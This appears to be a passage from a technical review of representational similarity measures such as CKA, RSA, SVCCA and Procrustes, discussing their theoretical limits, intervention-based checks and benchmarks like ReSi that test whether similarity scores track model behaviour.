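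This is 0 when the preferred directions line up with north, east, south and west, and 0.5 when they fall halfway between. The responses to those four inputs are all equally far apart in the first case, while in the second, responses to neighbouring directions are closer together than responses to opposite ones. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82. The RSA score is undefined because a correlation requires the distances in each layer to vary.

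Two layers have the same table of dot products only if a rotation or reflection turns one set of activations into the other. Turning the compass rotates the inputs, but it doesn't usually rotate the neurons' responses, because the neurons replace negative numbers with zero.

The effect also appears in networks that learn their own representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. In each network, the hidden neurons responded most strongly to different, roughly evenly spaced angles, but the offset of those angles varied between networks. CKA between networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to the offset (correlation 0.03).

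More neurons can make the problem disappear. If n is a multiple of four and each neuron still responds to half the circle, the similarity between inputs at right angles varies by

(2/n) tan(π/n)

which is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. But a large layer may not use all its neurons independently. In one experiment, a penalty on total activity left only 4 of 15 neurons active, and the similarities again depended on which way those four pointed. Neurons that respond to a narrower range of angles also make the effect larger.

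The versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. A network that must distinguish a 6 from a 9 must use the digit's orientation. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that similarities in three standard image models vary with the rotation of a picture, but did not show that this variation is irrelevant to what the models do.

### When the task does fix the distances

The symmetry results cover only a narrow set of changes to a layer. Braun and colleagues study all the hidden representations that a two-layer linear network can use for a given task, and work out when the task determines the distances between inputs in those representations.

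The small layers B (neurons 10a and c) and C (neurons a and 10c) have an RSA score of −0.49, but the next layer can compute the same outputs from either. To output the patterns a and c, it can multiply B's neurons by 0.1 and 1, or C's by 1 and 0.1.

Requiring the network to perform well on new data doesn't remove this freedom, and neither does requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs. Both depend only on the combined effect of the two sets of weights. Noise in the weights themselves is different. Strong activations magnify errors in the next layer's weights, while large weights in the next layer magnify errors in the activations. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is lowest when the network minimises

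‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H is the matrix of hidden activations and W₂ the next layer's weights. For both B and C, this sum is about 405. The lowest possible value is 8, which the network reaches by giving both patterns a strength of 0.71. Rotating that layer doesn't change the sum, but it doesn't change the distances either, so every optimal solution has the same RDM.

Minimising the size of the two weight matrices also leads to a single RDM, though it can be a different one. Two networks may therefore compute the same function and still get an imperfect RSA score, even when each network's constraints fix its distances. Braun and colleagues conclude that RSA reliably reflects function only when the constraints force a unique table of similarities.

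They tested nonlinear networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After ordinary training from small starting weights, the similarities between images in the hidden layer reflected the ten digits. They then altered the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other alterations preserved the outputs exactly but usually made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, as the linear theory predicts.

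Ordinary training is unlikely to produce contrived representations. Gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, which may be why separately trained networks resemble one another as much as they do. Some of this similarity may then reflect which solutions training tends to reach, as well as the function the networks share.

Theory also gives some support for using similarity as evidence. Sun and Toneva prove, under certain assumptions, that if each of two representations predicts the other well linearly, the explanations of the two models can differ only to a limited extent. This condition is stricter than a high RSA score, which doesn't involve predicting one layer from the other. Conversely, Almudévar and Ortega point out that two models can carry the same information about a task and still differ because they discard different irrelevant details.

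### Choosing inputs that separate the explanations

The simplest check is to change the test inputs. Dujmović and colleagues recommend more varied datasets, experiments that manipulate one property at a time, and "controversial" stimuli, for which competing models make different predictions. In their experiments, removing the added pixel made the misleading RSA score collapse.

Choosing test inputs that all have the same value for the easy feature can also counter the bias towards easy features. E is then zero for every pair, and only differences in the hard feature remain. In the calculation above, the score with the hard-task network would rise from 0.10 to 1. For a part-of-speech comparison, one could use only nouns and see whether the language model still resembles the tagger. If it does, the two models share something besides the distinction between nouns and other words.

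This check works only for explanations a researcher has thought of. It also cannot make networks P and Q look alike, because their dissimilarity comes from how they represent the hard feature, not an easy one.

### Removing variance or keeping only what matters

Another option is to keep all the inputs and use regression to subtract the easy feature from the activations before calculating distances. This avoids having to find inputs that share the easy feature, but other variance may still obscure the hard one. In the network where the easy feature accounted for just over half the variance and the hard one about 5 percent, the hard feature would still make up only about a tenth of the remaining variance.

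Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, is not a simple fix. According to the 2025 follow-up, a network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its last hidden layer to produce them, so equal weighting would mostly amplify directions that don't affect the outputs.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes a measure that keeps only the dimensions relevant to the task. In its simulation, RSA scores soon stopped changing with the correlation between task-relevant signals because the irrelevant signals were also correlated. The new measure avoids that problem, but it requires a known task and leaves out anything a model represents for other purposes.

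### Intervening on the representation

Neither of these checks shows that a model uses the pattern it shares with a reference. An interchange intervention tests this directly. Researchers run the model on one input, replace part of a layer's activity with the activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If a language model uses certain directions to predict that a noun comes next, copying the activity along those directions from a sentence that calls for a noun into one that calls for a verb should make nouns more likely.

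*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses gradient descent to search for suitable directions, which can combine many neurons, and scores them by the share of interventions that have the predicted effect. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) extends the idea to pairs of networks by searching for a reversible mapping between their representations. It evaluates the mapping partly by its effect on behaviour.

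A related method, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination works. *Model Alignment Search* cites evidence that even networks trained on notably different tasks can pass this test, so success with a trained connection is weak evidence that two networks compute the same thing.

An intervention can show that a matching pattern has no effect on the model's output, but it can't show that a pattern is the only one the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong change to one feature may override another that would normally contribute. They also point out that researchers often choose what to intervene on by looking for strong patterns in the activations, so they may never test a weak but essential feature.

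## Do the scores track differences in what models do?

Intervening on a layer tests one pattern in one model. To judge a similarity measure as a whole, researchers compare many networks and check whether those with dissimilar layers also behave differently. In an early test, *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?* (Yellapragada, 2020) compares image classifiers of seven designs trained on CIFAR-100. For each pair of networks, the thesis measures the linear CKA between their features and the distance between their predicted class probabilities. The rank correlation between the two was −0.75, so networks with similar features usually made similar predictions. But output agreement varied widely among many pairs with the same CKA score. Pairs of untrained networks all had nearly identical outputs regardless of their CKA score, because an untrained network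 gives every class about the same probability.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues borrowed two terms from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if its score changes when something important about a layer changes, and specific if its score stays steady when nothing important does. They first ran a simple test of each property on BERT models with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

To test specificity, they compared BERT models trained from different seeds, averaging over five pairs. Such models make very similar predictions on ordinary inputs, so their corresponding layers should be close. CKA did best, placing layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. The Procrustes distance made this distinction only when the layers within a model were four or five apart. PWCCA never made it, as described earlier.

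To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones in film reviews. They called the damage detectable once the distance between the original layer and the reduced one exceeded the usual distance between layers trained from two different seeds. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe started at 80 percent accuracy and guessing would give 50 percent.

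| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA showed a detectable change, the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

A short derivation shows why CKA changes so late. Let λᵢ again be the squared singular values of the centred layer, and compare the layer with a copy that keeps only its strongest components. The formulas for the two measures become

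CKA = √( Σ λᵢ² over kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components )

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√( Σ λᵢ over kept components / Σ λᵢ over all components )

The Procrustes distance depends on the share of variance that remains, while CKA depends on the share of squared variance. If a layer has 10 directions with a variance of 10 and 90 with a variance of 1, deleting the 90 weak directions removes 47 percent of the variance. The Procrustes distance rises to 0.74, about half its maximum, but CKA falls only from 1 to 0.96.

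Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA or RSA. SVCCA, with its usual average, would score 1 at every stage of the deletion test, because the original layer still contains every direction left in the copy. PWCCA presumably avoided this problem because the paper's formula sums over all the neurons of the first layer, which would count each deleted direction as a correlation of zero.

### Correlating distance with accuracy

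Both tests rest on intuitions about which differences matter. Ding and colleagues replaced the intuitions with measurements:

1. Collect layers that differ in some known way, such as depth, seed or the number of deleted components.
2. Choose a task, and take the layer with the highest accuracy on it as the standard.
3. For every other layer, record how far its accuracy falls below the standard's and how far the similarity measure places it from the standard.
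4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

A good measure should correlate highly, but not perfectly, on many such tests, because layers can differ in ways that a single task does not reveal. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the language models.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
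| Seed and depth | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Procrustes distance came first or second on all six tests. CKA did best when depth varied and worst when components were missing, and PWCCA did the opposite. The two tests that vary depth are probably the easiest, because probe accuracy changes a lot with depth and a measure could do well just by giving layers that are far apart a large distance.

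The test on misleading sentence pairs used 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. On misleading pairs, where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but does not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The researchers calculated the distances between the models' layers from ordinary sentences alone, but these distances still carried information about how the models would behave on the misleading pairs.

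How informative the scores are depends on the layer. In layer 7, all three measures had a correlation of about 0.65. In the last layer, PWCCA was still at 0.57 and Procrustes at 0.47, but CKA had dropped to 0.19. From layer 9 onwards, the plain mean of the canonical correlations did slightly better than PWCCA, so PWCCA's weighting did not help here.

No measure did well in the last two rows. For these, Ding and colleagues combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to make 100 smaller BERT models, then tested them on sentence pairs with antonyms or numbers. Results were even weaker for image networks, where the average correlation with accuracy was 0.06 for both Procrustes and CKA across 100 ResNets and 19 kinds of image distortion. Ding and colleagues note that accuracy varied less in these tests than on the misleading sentence pairs, so there was less difference to detect.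 They offer the tests as a challenge for future measures.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* applies this approach much more widely, across 24 similarity measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests use two ways of deciding which models should look similar.

Grounding by prediction checks whether differences between models' layers track differences in their answers. For each design and dataset, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in random seed, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates the layer differences with differences in accuracy. Another correlates them with differences in individual outputs, which is more precise because two models can both be right 90 percent of the time and make different mistakes.

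Grounding by design uses the way the researchers trained the models. They made groups of five models each, and a good measure should give a higher score to two models from the same group than to two from different groups. The groups differ in one of three ways:

- how many of the training labels are random;
- how often the training data contain a shortcut, an artificial feature that gives away the label;
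- how heavily the researchers altered the training examples to make the model robust.

The remaining test concerns the order of layers within one network. If i ≤ j < k ≤ l, layers i and l should be no more similar than layers j and k.

The table shows the results for BERT on the film-review sentences. The rows for accuracy, outputs and layer order give Spearman correlations, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. The other three rows give the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair scores above every mixed pair. Random scoring would give an area of about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

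| Test | SVCCA | PWCCA | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Shortcuts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Altered training examples | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Order of layers | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

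PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but scored lowest of the five measures on every other test. SVCCA, RSA, CKA and Procrustes all tracked differences in outputs moderately well, but none of them tracked differences in accuracy. The correlations are rough because the 45 pairs come from ten models, so pairs that share a model are not independent. The entries of an RDM have the same problem because they share inputs.

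The results change with the network. For ResNet18, an image classifier, RSA and CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly, while SVCCA scored 0.55. On altered training examples, RSA scored 0.98 and SVCCA 0.40. But SVCCA and CKA perfectly identified the networks trained on random labels, while RSA scored 0.75. PWCCA's correlation for the order of layers fell from 1.00 to 0.11.

No measure ranked first for language, images and graphs alike. On average across the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of nearest neighbours, did best on images. Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains, which fits the earlier results, while SVCCA and RSA did not stand out. For language models, the benchmark paper recommends CKA or distance correlation, a close relative of CKA.

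These rankings apply to one version of each measure. *ReSi* does not examine how other choices, such as a different distance for RSA, would change them. Such choices can make a large difference, since two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they rescale the layers beforehand scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the random-label test for BERT.

### Combining several layers

Apart from its test of layer order, *ReSi* compares models only at their last hidden layer, although a model's behaviour depends on all its layers. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine several layers of a network before comparing it with another. They convert each layer's centred table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities for a random walk, in which each step tends to lead to a similar input. They then multiply the chosen layers' probability tables together, do the same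 for the other network, and compare the two products using CKA's formula.

Centring in CKA removes the terms that turned the similarities into probabilities, so the method amounts to multiplying the centred similarity tables themselves. This gives the most weight to patterns that are strong in every chosen layer.

For BERT, combining layers raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from CKA's −0.06 to 0.43, higher than any of the 24 original measures. For SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The correlation with differences in outputs rose from 0.52 to 0.66 for SmolLM2 but fell from 0.48 to 0.40 for BERT. On the two stress tests where every measure had done badly, the new method reached 0.41 for antonyms (the previous best was 0.24) and 0.20 for numbers (the previous best was 0.12). Combining layers didn't help with residual image networks.

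Layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. If Khandait and Gerken chose the layers using the same models they then scored, some of the improvement may come from trying several choices. The main comparison also sets a method that uses several layers against measures that use one, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the tables works better than averaging CKA over the same layers.

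### Do similar models work together better?

These benchmarks only measure how a single model answers questions. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied how language models behave towards one another. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model paired with itself. The pairs played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative writing tasks. In one game, a model chooses a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner tries to guess the word.

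Potter and colleagues measured similarity separately from the games. They ran about 1,000 texts through both models, calculated CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and averaged the results. They then fitted the equation

outcome = α + β · CKA + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

where uᵢ and vⱼ allow for the general tendencies of the two models, such as one being better at word games. The slope β therefore shows how the outcome changes with similarity after allowing for who is playing.

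Similar models cooperated better in the word game, where correct guesses rose by about 66 percent from the least similar pair to the most similar. They also produced less varied writing. When a pair wrote ten haiku, the number of clearly different ones fell by 3.4 for each unit increase in CKA, although writing quality showed no trend. The main results held across four sets of texts and four versions of CKA, including two that correct for its upward bias.

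CKA might only reflect something simpler, so Potter and colleagues controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer, or differed in size. CKA remained the strongest predictor. Its effect on cooperation was only 0.06 standard deviations from the lowest similarity to the highest, but that figure is hard to interpret if the standard deviation also includes differences between the games.

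The averaging also makes the score depend on how much a model's own layers resemble one another. A model whose layers are all alike tends to get a high average with any similar partner, while a model whose layers differ gets a low average even with itself. Gemma 3 4B and 12B, two models from the same family, had the lowest score, 0.106. The trends persisted when Potter and colleagues matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, so the averaging doesn't account for them.

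The early layers predicted both cooperation and variety best. Potter and colleagues suggest that models cooperate more easily when they share a basic grasp of words. The last layer, which most benchmarks use, therefore isn't always the most informative. But the study used existing models, which differ in many ways besides similarity, and measured similarity only with CKA. It can't show that making two models more similar would make them cooperate, or that SVCCA or RSA would predict the same outcomes.

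### Choosing what to compare

Potter and colleagues found about the same effect whichever texts they used to measure similarity, but *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that in vision models the relationship between similarity and behaviour depends on the dataset. Similarities between self-supervised models, which learn without labels, were more consistent across datasets than those between image classifiers.

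Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. They tested this on vowels, which phoneticians can place on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. The distances between vowels on this plane provide a standard that doesn't depend on any model. They averaged each model's activations over all recordings of each vowel, then used RSA to compare the distances between vowels in the model with those on the plane.

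They did this for 15 languages and 27 representations. The median score was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple acoustic features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks. The pretrained models scored only about 0.05 higher than the simple features, so their lead over untrained networks may not show that training helps a model represent vowels.

That advantage depends heavily on which vowels the comparison includes. In English, two random selections of five vowels gave advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the advantage. The number of vowels hardly mattered, but merging the 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03.

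Changing the measure had less effect on the advantage. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all gave the pretrained models similar advantages, after allowing for the range of each measure, and ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order. But much of that agreement came from the large difference between trained and untrained networks. Without the untrained networks, the English rankings from RSA and Procrustes correlated at only 0.64. Rankings from two random selections of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, and those from selections of five vowels at 0.31. So the paper's claim holds for the size of the advantage and for rankings based on a few categories, but with more categories, changing the measure changed the ranking more than changing the vowels did.

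Another choice was to compare a deep model's best layer with a method that has only one layer. This gave the deep model many more chances of a high score and accounted for 46 percent of the reported margin.

The study covers one property of speech and doesn't test SVCCA. Its warning about merging categories applies only when each row of the activation matrix averages many inputs. When each row is a single input, researchers still have to choose which inputs to include. In a comparison with a tagger, for example, leaving out punctuation or rare words could change some models' scores more than others.

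### Is behaviour the right standard?

Without an outside standard, researchers can judge a similarity measure only by intuition or by its agreement with other measures. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) also use behaviour as an outside standard in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead judges measures by whether they recover known structure, such as the groups that vision models belong to.

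One objection is that behaviour may depend on very few of a layer's directions. With two possible answers, as in the film-review task, a linear classifier on BERT's last layer uses only one of its 768 directions. Two models could agree on every review and still differ in the other 767. A measure that accurately captured those differences would correlate weakly with the models' answers.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that several existing similarity measures average over many possible tasks. A task here is a list of target values z, one per input, and each layer's predictions come from the linear readout that best predicts z. The dot product of the two layers' predictions measures how similar they are, and the similarity measures average this quantity over many possible targets. For CCA, if the targets favour no direction, the average is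 proportional to the sum of the squared canonical correlations. A network's actual task is only one of these targets, so we should expect even a good measure to correlate only moderately with behaviour.

Behaviour also depends on what the network does after the layer being compared. Yellapragada built an extreme example from two networks that shared frozen layers. Each had its own final layer, which received a different part of the shared features. One learned to tell cats from dogs, and the other learned the same task with the labels swapped. Both were about 98 percent accurate on their own labels, so they nearly always gave opposite answers, but CKA between their shared features was 0.99. The score is correct because the features are the same, but the networks use them differently.

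Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) make the same distinction between encoding information and using it, and argue that methods such as RSA mostly capture encoding. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tests the distinction by switching off groups of neurons and checking whether similarity scores track the resulting drop in the network's own performance or the drop in what a linear readout can extract. A score meant to show what a layer contains could reasonably track only the drop in the linear readout.

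For studying behaviour, comparing outputs directly is more reliable than using a similarity score that correlates with them at 0.5. Similarity scores are useful when the outputs can't be compared, for instance because the models do different tasks, or when the behaviour of interest hasn't been observed yet, as in the result on misleading sentence pairs.

Comparing a language model with a tagger requires yet another standard, because the purpose is to find out which property a layer represents. The shortcut test in *ReSi* comes closest, as it checks whether a measure can distinguish models that rely on different features. For ResNet18, RSA and CKA could do this perfectly. For BERT, the best of the 24 measures scored only 0.64, and SVCCA scored 0.36. A more direct test would be to train language models that represent parts of speech to different, known degrees, then check whether their similarity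 to a tagger rises in the same order.
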